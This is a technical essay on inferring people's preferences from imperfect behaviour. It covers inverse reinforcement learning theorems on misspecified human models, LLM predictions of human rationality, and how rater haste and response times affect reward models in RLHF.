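The observer learned nothing about speed from the driver who planned furthest, since guessing would also give 25%. She merged in the same way whatever her weight on speed. The more near-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The probabilities are what we would expect if the driver who planned three steps ahead left the road for two of the four weights, and the one who planned five steps ahead did so for only one. The observer therefore learned whether each of these drivers had a weight above or below a threshold. Chan and colleagues started the second method's search from the true weights, so its figures are less impressive than they look.

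The advantage is possible but not guaranteed. Many strengths of each flaw, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, and Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each flaw after running the simulations. The advantage also depends on the observer having an accurate model of the flaw.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act near-sightedly when demonstrating something to a robot. A short deadline might make them do this without training, but it would probably also add noise, and the observer would still have to find out how far ahead each person was planning.

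### Drivers who overlook what is on the road

A person may plan to the end of the route and still go wrong because she has left something out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans perfectly in a simplified picture of the road. The picture contains only some of the objects, and she chooses it with probability

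$$P(C) \propto \exp\big(V(C) - |C| + H(C)\big)$$

where *C* is the set of objects she attends to. *V*(*C*) is how well she would really do with a plan based on those objects, |*C*| is the number of objects, and *H*(*C*) is a bias towards or away from certain kinds. In the simplest version, *H* adds a number λ for each object of a given kind, so a driver from a warm place might have a negative λ for ice.

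The observer knows what the driver wants and has to infer her biases. Banerjee and colleagues tested this inference on 1,000 simulated drivers in a grid with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately, because the penalty for hitting one was 100 points.

Suppose noticing an ice patch improves a driver's expected score by 8. Under the formula, if she has no bias, the odds that she notices it are exp(8 − 1), or about 1,100 to 1. If λ is −10, the odds fall to exp(−3), so she notices it about 5% of the time and an observer can detect the bias from her driving. But if noticing a parked car improves her score by 90, she will notice it almost every time with either λ, and an observer cannot tell whether she is biased.

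Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who tends not to notice ice. They allowed the method to add a reward for driving over ice and to adjust the noise and the discount factor. None of the combinations they tried reproduced the driver's behavior in this scene. The closest imitation was noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also crossed the first of two ice patches and mostly avoided the second, while the driver crossed both about equally often.

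The next test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other vehicles moved as they had in real life, but the 215 drivers whose biases the method estimated were again simulated, and each attended to only one other vehicle. The method recovered each driver's biases from 80 short drives totaling about 12 minutes. This shows that it works in realistic traffic when its assumptions are true. It has not yet been tested on human drivers, whose attention shifts as they drive and whose wishes the observer may not know.

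The model does not include time, but it could represent haste by raising the cost of attending to each object, which Banerjee and colleagues set at 1. The hurried people who chose a gamble after looking at only one option behaved as though that cost had risen. In the grid, however, raising the cost of every object by 5 has the same effect as lowering every λ by 5. To tell haste from general inattention, an observer would again need to see the driver both when she was late and when she had time to spare.

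### Language models that expect people to be rational

Software increasingly takes the observer's place, and it can make the same mistake. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five large language models of that time, the kind of program behind chatbots, could predict which of two gambles a person would choose. The test used 9,831 problems that real people had already answered. The table compares the choices with the rule of always choosing the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

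| | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always follow the rule. Its predictions also became more accurate, but they still missed much of what people did. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to the human participants' choices.

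The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the reasoning model named one gamble for each problem, while the human data are the shares of people who chose each gamble. A yes-or-no answer can match a yes-or-no rule more closely than a share can. But the pattern was much the same when Liu and colleagues asked for shares.

The models were also tested on the reverse task, inferring preferences from choices. They compared 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged which ones gave stronger evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Both rankings were close to the one that follows from assuming that choosers are rational apart from some noise. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and people's was 0.87.

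People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, which makes human judgement a weaker standard for inferences like those of Evans and colleagues. Their human judges did allow for temptation, perhaps because Alice's odd route was a visible sign that something had gone wrong. There is no such sign in a choice between two bags of sweets, or in a hurried purchase if the observer doesn't know the buyer was in a hurry.

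*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) later found similar evidence with five models from 2024 and 2025. The models played a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If all the players are perfectly rational and expect the same of each other, they all pick 0. In an early experiment with people, nobody picked 0 and only 6% picked a number below 10. The models played against opponents described to match the groups in the original experiments, and behaved as if those opponents were more sophisticated than human players had assumed. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart". The result may not extend to other games, since Alekseenko and colleagues cite one in which language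 models reasoned less deeply than people.

Several tests from 2026 measured what newer models choose for themselves, not what they predict people will choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a four-parameter formula predicted the risky choices of reasoning models almost perfectly, and those of conversational models less well. If such models predict people's choices from their own, they will probably still overestimate how rational people are, but these tests did not check that.

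Models can also make human-looking choices for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products. Like people, all 12 picked the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical task. According to the theory behind the test, people do this because they start to care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues could measure both changes in ten of the models, and found them together in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt.

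## Proofs of how far wrong the human model can be

In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who knew what kind of flaw a demonstrator had could often infer her reward fairly well, even if he misjudged how strong the flaw was. An observer who doesn't know the kind of flaw has to infer from the same behaviour both what she wants and how she tries to get it. Several proofs show how little he can then learn, and how far a nearly correct model can mislead him.

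### Opposite wishes behind the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward into her behaviour. They assume the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help him.

Suppose the woman at the kiosk always buys coffee. She may want coffee and choose well, want tea and always choose what she wants least, or not care and buy coffee out of habit. All three explanations fit her purchases perfectly. Any reward fits any behaviour, because for every behaviour there is a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

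The perverse explanation exists for every planner and every reward. Write *p*(*R*) for the behaviour that planner *p* produces from reward *R*, and define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

so a perfect pursuer of one reward and a perfectly perverse pursuer of its opposite do the same things. The Boltzmann model has the same problem, since choices determine only the product of β and utility, and changing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. Observers normally avoid it by assuming that β is positive.

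This matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose an assistant will fetch her a drink, and the right drink is worth 10 more to her than the wrong one. If he brings tea and she wanted coffee, she loses 10. If he tosses a coin, she loses 5 on average. He cannot guarantee a smaller expected loss, because under any plan the expected losses for the two possible preferences add up to 10. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to extend this to longer tasks. Whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits her behaviour would make the loss at least half the largest possible.

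### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem here, even though "she wants tea but always buys what she wants least" sounds more contrived than "she wants coffee". They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

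Applying a planner to a reward produces the person's behaviour and takes only a short instruction, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few more instructions can turn a program for her behaviour into an explanation that reveals nothing about what she wants. For instance, the reward could be 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is about as simple as an explanation that fits can be. The opposite of the true explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity cannot rule it out either.

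These results hold for any programming language in which the basic steps are short. The rest of the argument is a conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a true account of human irrationality would need. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may give a different answer after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is false, the true explanation may be as simple as the empty ones, but simplicity still gives an observer no reason to choose it over its opposite.

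Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The argument still works if the measure includes how long the program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the empty explanations but not the opposite of the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they could not have learned from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones would let an observer infer the rest from data.

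In one example, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards probably beat his, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. An observer could tell them apart if he knew whether she decided by considering the cards or Bob's manner, but he would have to assume he can read her thoughts correctly. He could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but to learn what she wants from that, he has to assume that she does what she wants when she has the facts.

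### When a wrong model still gives the right reward

Most observers begin with a definite model, and it is more useful to know which errors in that model they can afford. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the question as follows. The observer assumes a model *f*, which turns rewards into behaviour, but the demonstrator really follows a different model *g*. With unlimited data, he settles on a reward *R*′ for which his model predicts exactly what he sees:

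$$f(R') = g(R^*)$$

where *R*\* is her true reward. His model tolerates the error if *R*′ is equivalent to *R*\* whatever her true reward may be.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires both rewards to have the same best ways of behaving. The stronger requires them to rank all ways of behaving, including partly random ones, in the same order. To meet the stronger standard at the kiosk, the observer needs to know the relative strengths of the woman's preferences as well as their order, such as whether she would rather have coffee for certain or an even chance of tea or juice.

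The proofs compare three models of the demonstrator: optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy. The optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions, while the maximum-entropy demonstrator maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions unpredictable.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
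| Boltzmann | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The optimal model is fragile because it treats everything the demonstrator does as a best action. If a tea lover buys coffee once by mistake, the observer concludes that she likes both equally.

The Boltzmann model tolerates more error, but an observer who uses it can identify the best option and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose the woman values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and juice at 0, β is 1, and her default distribution is 30% tea, 10% coffee and 60% juice. Under the choice rule that Ortega and Stocker used, she will buy tea 72% of the time, coffee 9% and juice 19%. An observer who ignores the default will correctly conclude that she likes tea best, but he will also conclude that she prefers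 juice to coffee, and will bring her juice when the kiosk runs out of tea.

The proofs show that if a time limit only lowers β, the observer can assume the wrong value and still rank all the options correctly. But he may get even her favourite wrong if the limit strengthens a habit until she usually buys something else, or if it stops her search before she finds the best option, as with the near-sighted demonstrator who walked to a reward of 4 and never saw the 10.

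None of the three models can guarantee the correct optimal behaviour if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for the results of each action. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising because researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but left that question for later work.

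### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all ways of behaving in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, he cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

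They explain the reason with a small environment in which a demonstrator can go straight to her destination or stop at another place on the way. Suppose, for example, that the direct route is worth 1 to her, the first leg of the detour is worth 0 and the second leg 2, and her discount factor is 0.90. The detour is then worth 0.90 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.8 more than the direct route. With β at 1, she takes the detour 69% of the time.

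The observer thinks her discount factor is 0.91. He knows β, so he can work out from her choices that the detour is worth 0.8 more, but many rewards would give that result. For any number *x*, he can add 0.91*x* to the reward for the first leg and subtract *x* from the reward for the second. These changes cancel out at a discount factor of 0.91, but they leave a difference of 0.01*x* at her actual discount factor.

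| Rewards | Direct | First leg | Second leg | Detour's advantage at 0.91 | Detour's advantage at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true rewards | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| One solution | 1 | 0 | 1.978 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Another solution | 1 | −91 | 101.978 | 0.80 | −0.22 |

Both solutions fit her behaviour perfectly. If he settles on the second and then plans a trip for her with the correct discount factor, he will send her by the direct route, which she likes less. This can still happen when the error in the discount factor is smaller, because a larger *x* compensates for it.

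A reward of −91 for the first leg is hard to believe. If the observer knows that the first leg is worth nothing to her, only the first solution remains, and his error is about 1%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, as long as the true reward is among those that remain. Their definition also concerns the worst case, so a single strange reward breaks the guarantee even if the observer would nearly always do well.

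They prove a similar result for errors about how the world works, using a grid with a slippery floor. When the demonstrator tries to move right, she is equally likely to go right, up-right or down-right, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives her 3 points for moving straight right and −3 for moving straight left. Another gives −3 for moving straight right but 3 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns an average of 1 point under both rewards, so she behaves the same way. On a dry floor, she would go right under the first reward and left under the second. An observer who doesn't realise the floor was slippery may infer the opposite of what she wants.

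Another of their theorems covers small errors of any kind. If a model turns similar rewards into similar behaviour, as the Boltzmann model does, then some small change in behaviour leads to a large error on their scale. When β is 1, a woman who prefers tea to coffee by only 0.01 buys tea 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers coffee by 0.01 buys tea 49.75% of the time. If the observer's model is off by half a percentage point, he infers the opposite of her preference.

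She would hardly notice if he brought her the wrong drink, and Skalse and Abate agree that such tiny preferences are not much of a worry by themselves. But excluding rewards with small numbers doesn't avoid the result, because in a sequential task large rewards can nearly cancel out, like the −91 and the 102, and leave only a slight preference between routes.

### A bound on the average error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a negative result. They describe the unknown reward by one or more numbers, θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed human model. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a large error in the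 inferred θ.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether she wants a low or a high one. The observer sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose θ is actually close to 0, and she greatly overrates a tiny range of numbers around 1. If the range is narrow enough, she will hardly ever pick from it, so her behaviour almost matches the observer's model. Yet the one pick he recorded is much more probable under her true θ than he thinks.

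The general proof does the same with any set of records by placing a narrow spike at every recorded action. The resulting error can be at least half the width of the range of possible rewards. The paper states a somewhat larger error, which is impossible when the inferred θ is in the middle of the range. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unrealistic because her oddities have to coincide with the actions the observer recorded. If the observer collected more data from her, most of the new picks would fall outside the spikes.

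Their positive theorem excludes demonstrators like this and concerns the average over many possible sets of data:

$$E\big[\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;E\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ̂ is the inferred value and θ\* the true one. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations she encounters, between π\*, her actual choice probabilities, and π̃, the probabilities that the observer's model gives for her true reward. Halving the divergence halves the largest squared error that the theorem allows.

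The number *c* comes from the theorem's main condition, which is that both sets of probabilities are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by *c*. The curve may rise, fall or have a single peak, but it can't have two peaks or a straight stretch.

With unlimited data, the observer chooses the θ that maximizes the average log-probability of the human's actions. Because the curve of this average bends downwards, its value at her true θ is below the maximum by at least *c*/2 times the squared distance between the two θs. This difference is at most the divergence, since no model can predict her actions better than her own probabilities do. So *c*/2 times the squared error is at most the divergence, which gives the bound. This argument needs the condition only for the observer's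 model. The published proof has a gap when data are limited, because its last step treats her actions as if she had chosen them under the inferred reward.

The bound is small only when *c* is large. If the observer uses the Boltzmann model with β at 1 and knows that tea's advantage over coffee is between −2 and 2, *c* is about 0.105. If the advantage can range from −5 to 5, *c* falls to about 0.0066, which makes the bound 16 times as large. People with preferences near either end of this wider range nearly always buy the same drink, so it is hard to tell from their choices how strong the preference is.

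### When the condition fails

Hong and colleagues explain that, under this condition, if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

A simple grid breaks this rule. In effect, going up leads to a choice between rewards of θ and 10 − θ, while another direction leads to a reward of 6. Going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the demonstrator go up cannot tell whether θ is high or low, even if the demonstrator plans well.

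Haste can also violate the condition. The near-sighted demonstrator's choices don't depend on the value of the far reward, so the curve for her behaviour is flat and no positive *c* fits it.

### Grids, moon landings and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. In three simulated grids, the demonstrator could head for a distant goal or stop at a closer reward of 1, while avoiding lava. The distant goal was worth 3, and the observer had to infer this from a range of 1 to 4. About 30% of moves went in an unintended direction.

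Some demonstrators underestimated how often this happened, so they took dangerous routes to the goal. Others had too low a discount factor and settled for the closer reward. The observer treated all of them as nearly optimal. His error grew as their behaviour diverged from his model, and small divergences always produced small errors.

The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how the craft flew. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

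In the test on human behaviour, ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which could make the pad seem closer to the observer than it was. The observer modelled the player as a mixture of a near-optimal player and the imitation program. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the imitation program's share increased.

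This result is encouraging but not surprising, because each new model in the test contained more of the behaviour that the observer was trying to explain. Adding a flaw to a model, such as a short planning depth, may improve its predictions in some situations and worsen them in others. The observer also had to infer only one number in each task, which leaves little room for the kind of ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe.

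### Why both sets of results can be right

The two groups measure error differently. If the observer infers that tea's advantage is −0.01 when it is really 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but he ranks the drinks in the wrong order, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. If he infers an advantage of 10 when it is really 1, the squared error is 81, but he ranks the drinks correctly, so his error on their scale is zero. An observer choosing a drink for her needs the ranking, while one weighing her preference against someone else's also needs to know its size.

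They also differ in which rewards and demonstrators they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the detour example. In that example, every value of *x* fits equally well, so the curve is flat in that direction and *c* would have to be zero. Skalse and Abate object that many rewards fit in most real tasks, and that Hong and colleagues did not establish how often their condition holds.

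Even when the bound applies, it may not help much. For example, the woman who prefers tea by 1 has a default of 80% coffee. An observer who leaves out the default infers that tea's advantage is −0.39, a squared error of 1.9. The divergence between her choices and his model is 0.23, so with *c* at 0.105 the bound on the squared error is about 4.5. His error is within the bound, but he still brings her coffee because he infers that she prefers it.

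Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. Suppose the demonstrator has five possible actions, rewards go up to 3, and she uses a discount factor of 0.97 while the observer assumes 0.98. By their formula, the divergence is at most 500, but an observer who treated all five actions as equally likely would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The small errors in their tests are therefore better evidence that a slightly wrong discount factor can be harmless than the formula is.

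### Learning the flaws from data

If a wrong model is risky, the observer might try to learn the right one. Chan and colleagues found that a flaw in the human's choices can even help an observer who models it correctly.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a demonstrator's flaws from her behaviour in several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss what appears to be an earlier version of the work and identify two assumptions it used to make progress.

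One possible assumption is that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks. If he has paid her for each time she found tea in several shops, he can study her mistakes and use them to interpret her own purchases. He also has to assume that she makes the same mistakes when she shops for herself, which would be doubtful if she took her time over the paid task and bought her own drinks in a rush.

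The other assumption is that her planner is close to the Boltzmann model. A program starts from that model and adjusts it only as far as her behaviour requires. This steers it away from the perverse explanation, which is far from that model. But if her flaws are large, the program may stop at a reward that needs a smaller adjustment than the true one.

### What several time limits add

An observer who sees the same person under several time limits doesn't need some of these assumptions. As with the timed puzzles, he can cancel out an unknown default if it stays the same. He can also rule out the Boltzmann model if the drink she buys most often changes with the time limit while her preferences stay the same.

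But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching an irrational person in many tasks does not necessarily reveal what she wants, and a time limit is just another feature of a task. The woman who bought tea 27% of the time with two seconds to choose and 40% with ten may prefer tea, or she may want coffee and choose worse the longer she thinks. Both explanations fit her choices at every time limit the observer could try.

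To choose between them, he has to assume that extra time brings her choices closer to what she wants. This is a much weaker assumption than a particular value of β, and it is usually sensible, but one of the eight students who chose between snacks followed their own ratings more closely when hurried. The assumption is also open to dispute when someone gives money away if deciding at once but keeps it after thinking, because the extra time may have shown them what they really wanted or only let them find an excuse.

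Observing her choices under several time limits may help distinguish between the table's solutions for the detour, depending on how haste affects her. If haste only lowers β, every solution still fits at every time limit, because they all give the detour the same advantage at the observer's discount factor. If haste instead makes her look only one leg ahead, the solutions predict different choices, because she would compare just the first leg with the direct route, which is worth 1. With β still at 1, she would take a first leg worth 0 about 27% of the time, but almost never one worth −91.

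The observer would still need to work out how haste affected the traveler's choices. If she takes the detour 69% of the time when she has plenty of time and 60% when she is hurried, she may just be choosing more carelessly, which the model represents as a lower β. Carelessness alone can't explain a fall to 27%, because lowering β could only bring the share closer to 50%. She may have looked only one leg ahead, or she may have a habit of going straight to her destination.

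## People who rate AI answers

Developers of AI assistants pay people, called raters, to compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a program that scores new answers, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. If the raters choose badly because they are short of time, their mistakes become part of the assistant's training.

### From comparisons to a reward model

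The scoring program is a neural network called a reward model, which gives each answer a number *r*. Its usual observation model is the Boltzmann formula for two options:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[\,r(A)-r(B)\,]\big)}$$

During training, a computer adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The network can then score answers that no rater has seen. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Ortega and Braun also used to measure the effort of thinking. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

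*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers normally use the same β for every comparison. The formula therefore treats a choice made in ten seconds like one made in ten minutes.

Changing β by the same factor for all comparisons would rescale the rewards without changing the ranking of answers, because choices determine only the product of β and reward. A higher β would make the rewards smaller relative to the penalty, but the developers could reduce the penalty in proportion and get the same assistant.

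This is a problem when raters' mistakes tend in one direction. Suppose a rater compares a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one. The correct answer is worth 1 more to her, and β is 1 because she is in a hurry, but the wrong answer's length shifts her log-odds by 1.5 in its favour. She then picks the correct answer only 38% of the time. If other raters share this bias, the reward model will score the long answer 0.5 higher, however many comparisons the developers collect. If extra time doubled β and left the bias unchanged, she would pick the correct answer 62% of the time.

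Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, observe that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to its factual accuracy. They attribute much of this to raters who can't judge reliably because of limited knowledge, limited resources or cognitive biases. More time would not remove all of these causes. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people can give poor feedback on difficult examples even with plenty of time and all the relevant information.

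### How long raters take

Rating times vary widely between people doing the same job. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, each story about 450 words long, on six dimensions. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, but individual medians ranged from 108 seconds to almost seven minutes. Reading both stories in 108 seconds would require a speed of about 500 words a minute and leave no time for the ratings.

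The researchers kept the data from one very fast rater. This person's pace was steady, and leaving them out changed the results about as much as leaving out a slower rater. The steady pace suggests that the rater did not suddenly start rushing, but they could have been skimming the whole time.

Rating time also depends on what raters are asked to judge, the length of the text, and the rater's experience. When raters assessed answers about climate change in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), they generally took longer to judge qualities such as completeness than style and tone. They finished the initial reading faster for one system whose answers were often shorter. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) reports that average completion times fell in all three of its rating tasks as raters gained experience.

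All these raters seem to have set their own pace, so we cannot tell from their times how haste affects a choice. Experiments that randomly give raters of AI answers more or less time are hard to find. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) collected comparisons from people under time constraints in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, but used these comparisons as an example of unreliable feedback, to test whether training still works when feedback is poor.

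Hurried raters might choose more randomly, favour longer answers out of habit, stop reading halfway or trust the more confident answer. Researchers could find out which by showing the same pairs of answers to raters randomly assigned a limit of one minute or five minutes.

### Speed as a sign of strength

Developers could also use rating times without controlling them, by treating a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. In the simple drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals *v*/*a*, the drift divided by the boundary. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to estimate preferences from many different pairs.

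They describe each pair by the differences *x* between the options' features, and assume that the drift is a weighted sum of these differences, with weights θ. For each pair that a person has seen several times, they calculate

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i t_i} \;\approx\; x^{\top}\frac{\theta}{a}$$

where *c*ᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the choice and *t*ᵢ is the decision time. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce these ratios. Suppose a rater picks the better answer nine times out of ten in two different pairs, taking four seconds on average for one and two seconds for the other. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.4, so her preference in the second pair appears to be twice as strong, although her choices were equally consistent.

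Decision times help most when preferences are strong. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a single pair, with the boundary at 1. Information is the reciprocal of the variance the estimate would have after one comparison, so doubling the information per comparison halves the number of comparisons needed.

| Drift | Favourite chosen | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
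|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

With a drift of 3, the rater almost always chooses her favourite. An observer who sees only her choices would need about 34 times as many comparisons to measure the strength of her preference as well as an observer who also sees her response times. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip most of the products it recommends. The shop can tell from the skips that customers don't want these products, but it needs the speed of each skip to tell how little they want them.

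Li and colleagues tested the estimator in a system that selects which pair of options to show next and must find a person's favourite within a fixed total time. In simulations based on three existing datasets of human choices, the system made fewer mistakes when it used decision times as well as choices.

Raters of AI answers usually see each pair only once, so developers can't calculate an average response time for each pair. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead uses an estimate *t* of that average, which a second model can learn from other pairs. If *t* were 10% too high, the reward difference *r* would come out 9% too low if developers found it in the obvious way, by minimising the average of (*Y* − *rt*)², where *Y* is the choice.

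They avoid most of this error by starting with a rough reward difference, r̃, learned from choices alone. With *T* for the recorded time, they then minimise

$$E\Big[\big(Y-(T-t)\,\tilde r-r\,t\big)^2\Big]$$

Write *r*₀ and *t*₀ for the true reward difference and the true average time. With the boundary at 1, the average of *Y* is *r*₀*t*₀, so for any given pair the expression is smallest when *rt* = *r*₀*t*₀ − (*t*₀ − *t*)r̃. Subtracting *r*₀*t* from both sides gives

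$$(r-r_0)\,t=(t_0-t)(r_0-\tilde r)$$

The remaining error in *r* is proportional to the product of the errors in *t* and r̃. If *t* is 10% too high and r̃ is 20% too low, *r* is only 1.8% too low. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. With their method, which also uses response times, the error grows only polynomially. They also report that the method outperforms using choices alone on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. These tests are weak evidence about real raters, whose response times may not follow the model.

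Both methods have to subtract latency from the response time. This is a particular problem with long answers because latency includes the time spent reading. Li and colleagues found that not knowing the latency made little difference in their tests, and Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in it do little harm to their method. But when a rater has to read two stories, the error may be minutes long. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that latency may also depend on the text.

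Suppose a rater reads one pair of answers for 180 seconds and decides in 20, then reads a shorter pair for 120 seconds and decides in 60. Her total times are 200 and 180 seconds, so an observer who doesn't subtract reading time will think the second choice was slightly easier, although it took her three times as long to decide.

### When raters want different things

Developers usually train reward models on many people's choices as if everyone had the same preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how response times could reveal the average preference of a group whose members' preferences differ.

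For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A with a drift of 1, and the other 40% prefer answer B with a drift of 3. With the boundary at 1, A wins 53% of the comparisons, because most people prefer it and strong preferences produce only slightly more votes than moderate ones. The reward model will score A slightly higher. But the average drift towards A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, which favours B.

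Echenique and colleagues correct this by weighting each choice by how quickly the rater made it. They prove that only one smooth weighting gives the right average for every possible mixture of preferences. With the boundary at 1, the weight is about 4 for a choice made after 0.2 units of time, 1 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after 1 unit. The method works even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. If the observer doesn't know the boundary, he can estimate it from the fastest times.

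The weighting gives a lot of influence to raters who click without reading. A choice made after 0.05 units of time has a weight of 19. If careless raters always click on the left-hand answer and the researchers randomise the positions, these choices cancel out on average and only add noise. If careless raters always click on the longer answer, the result will favour long answers.

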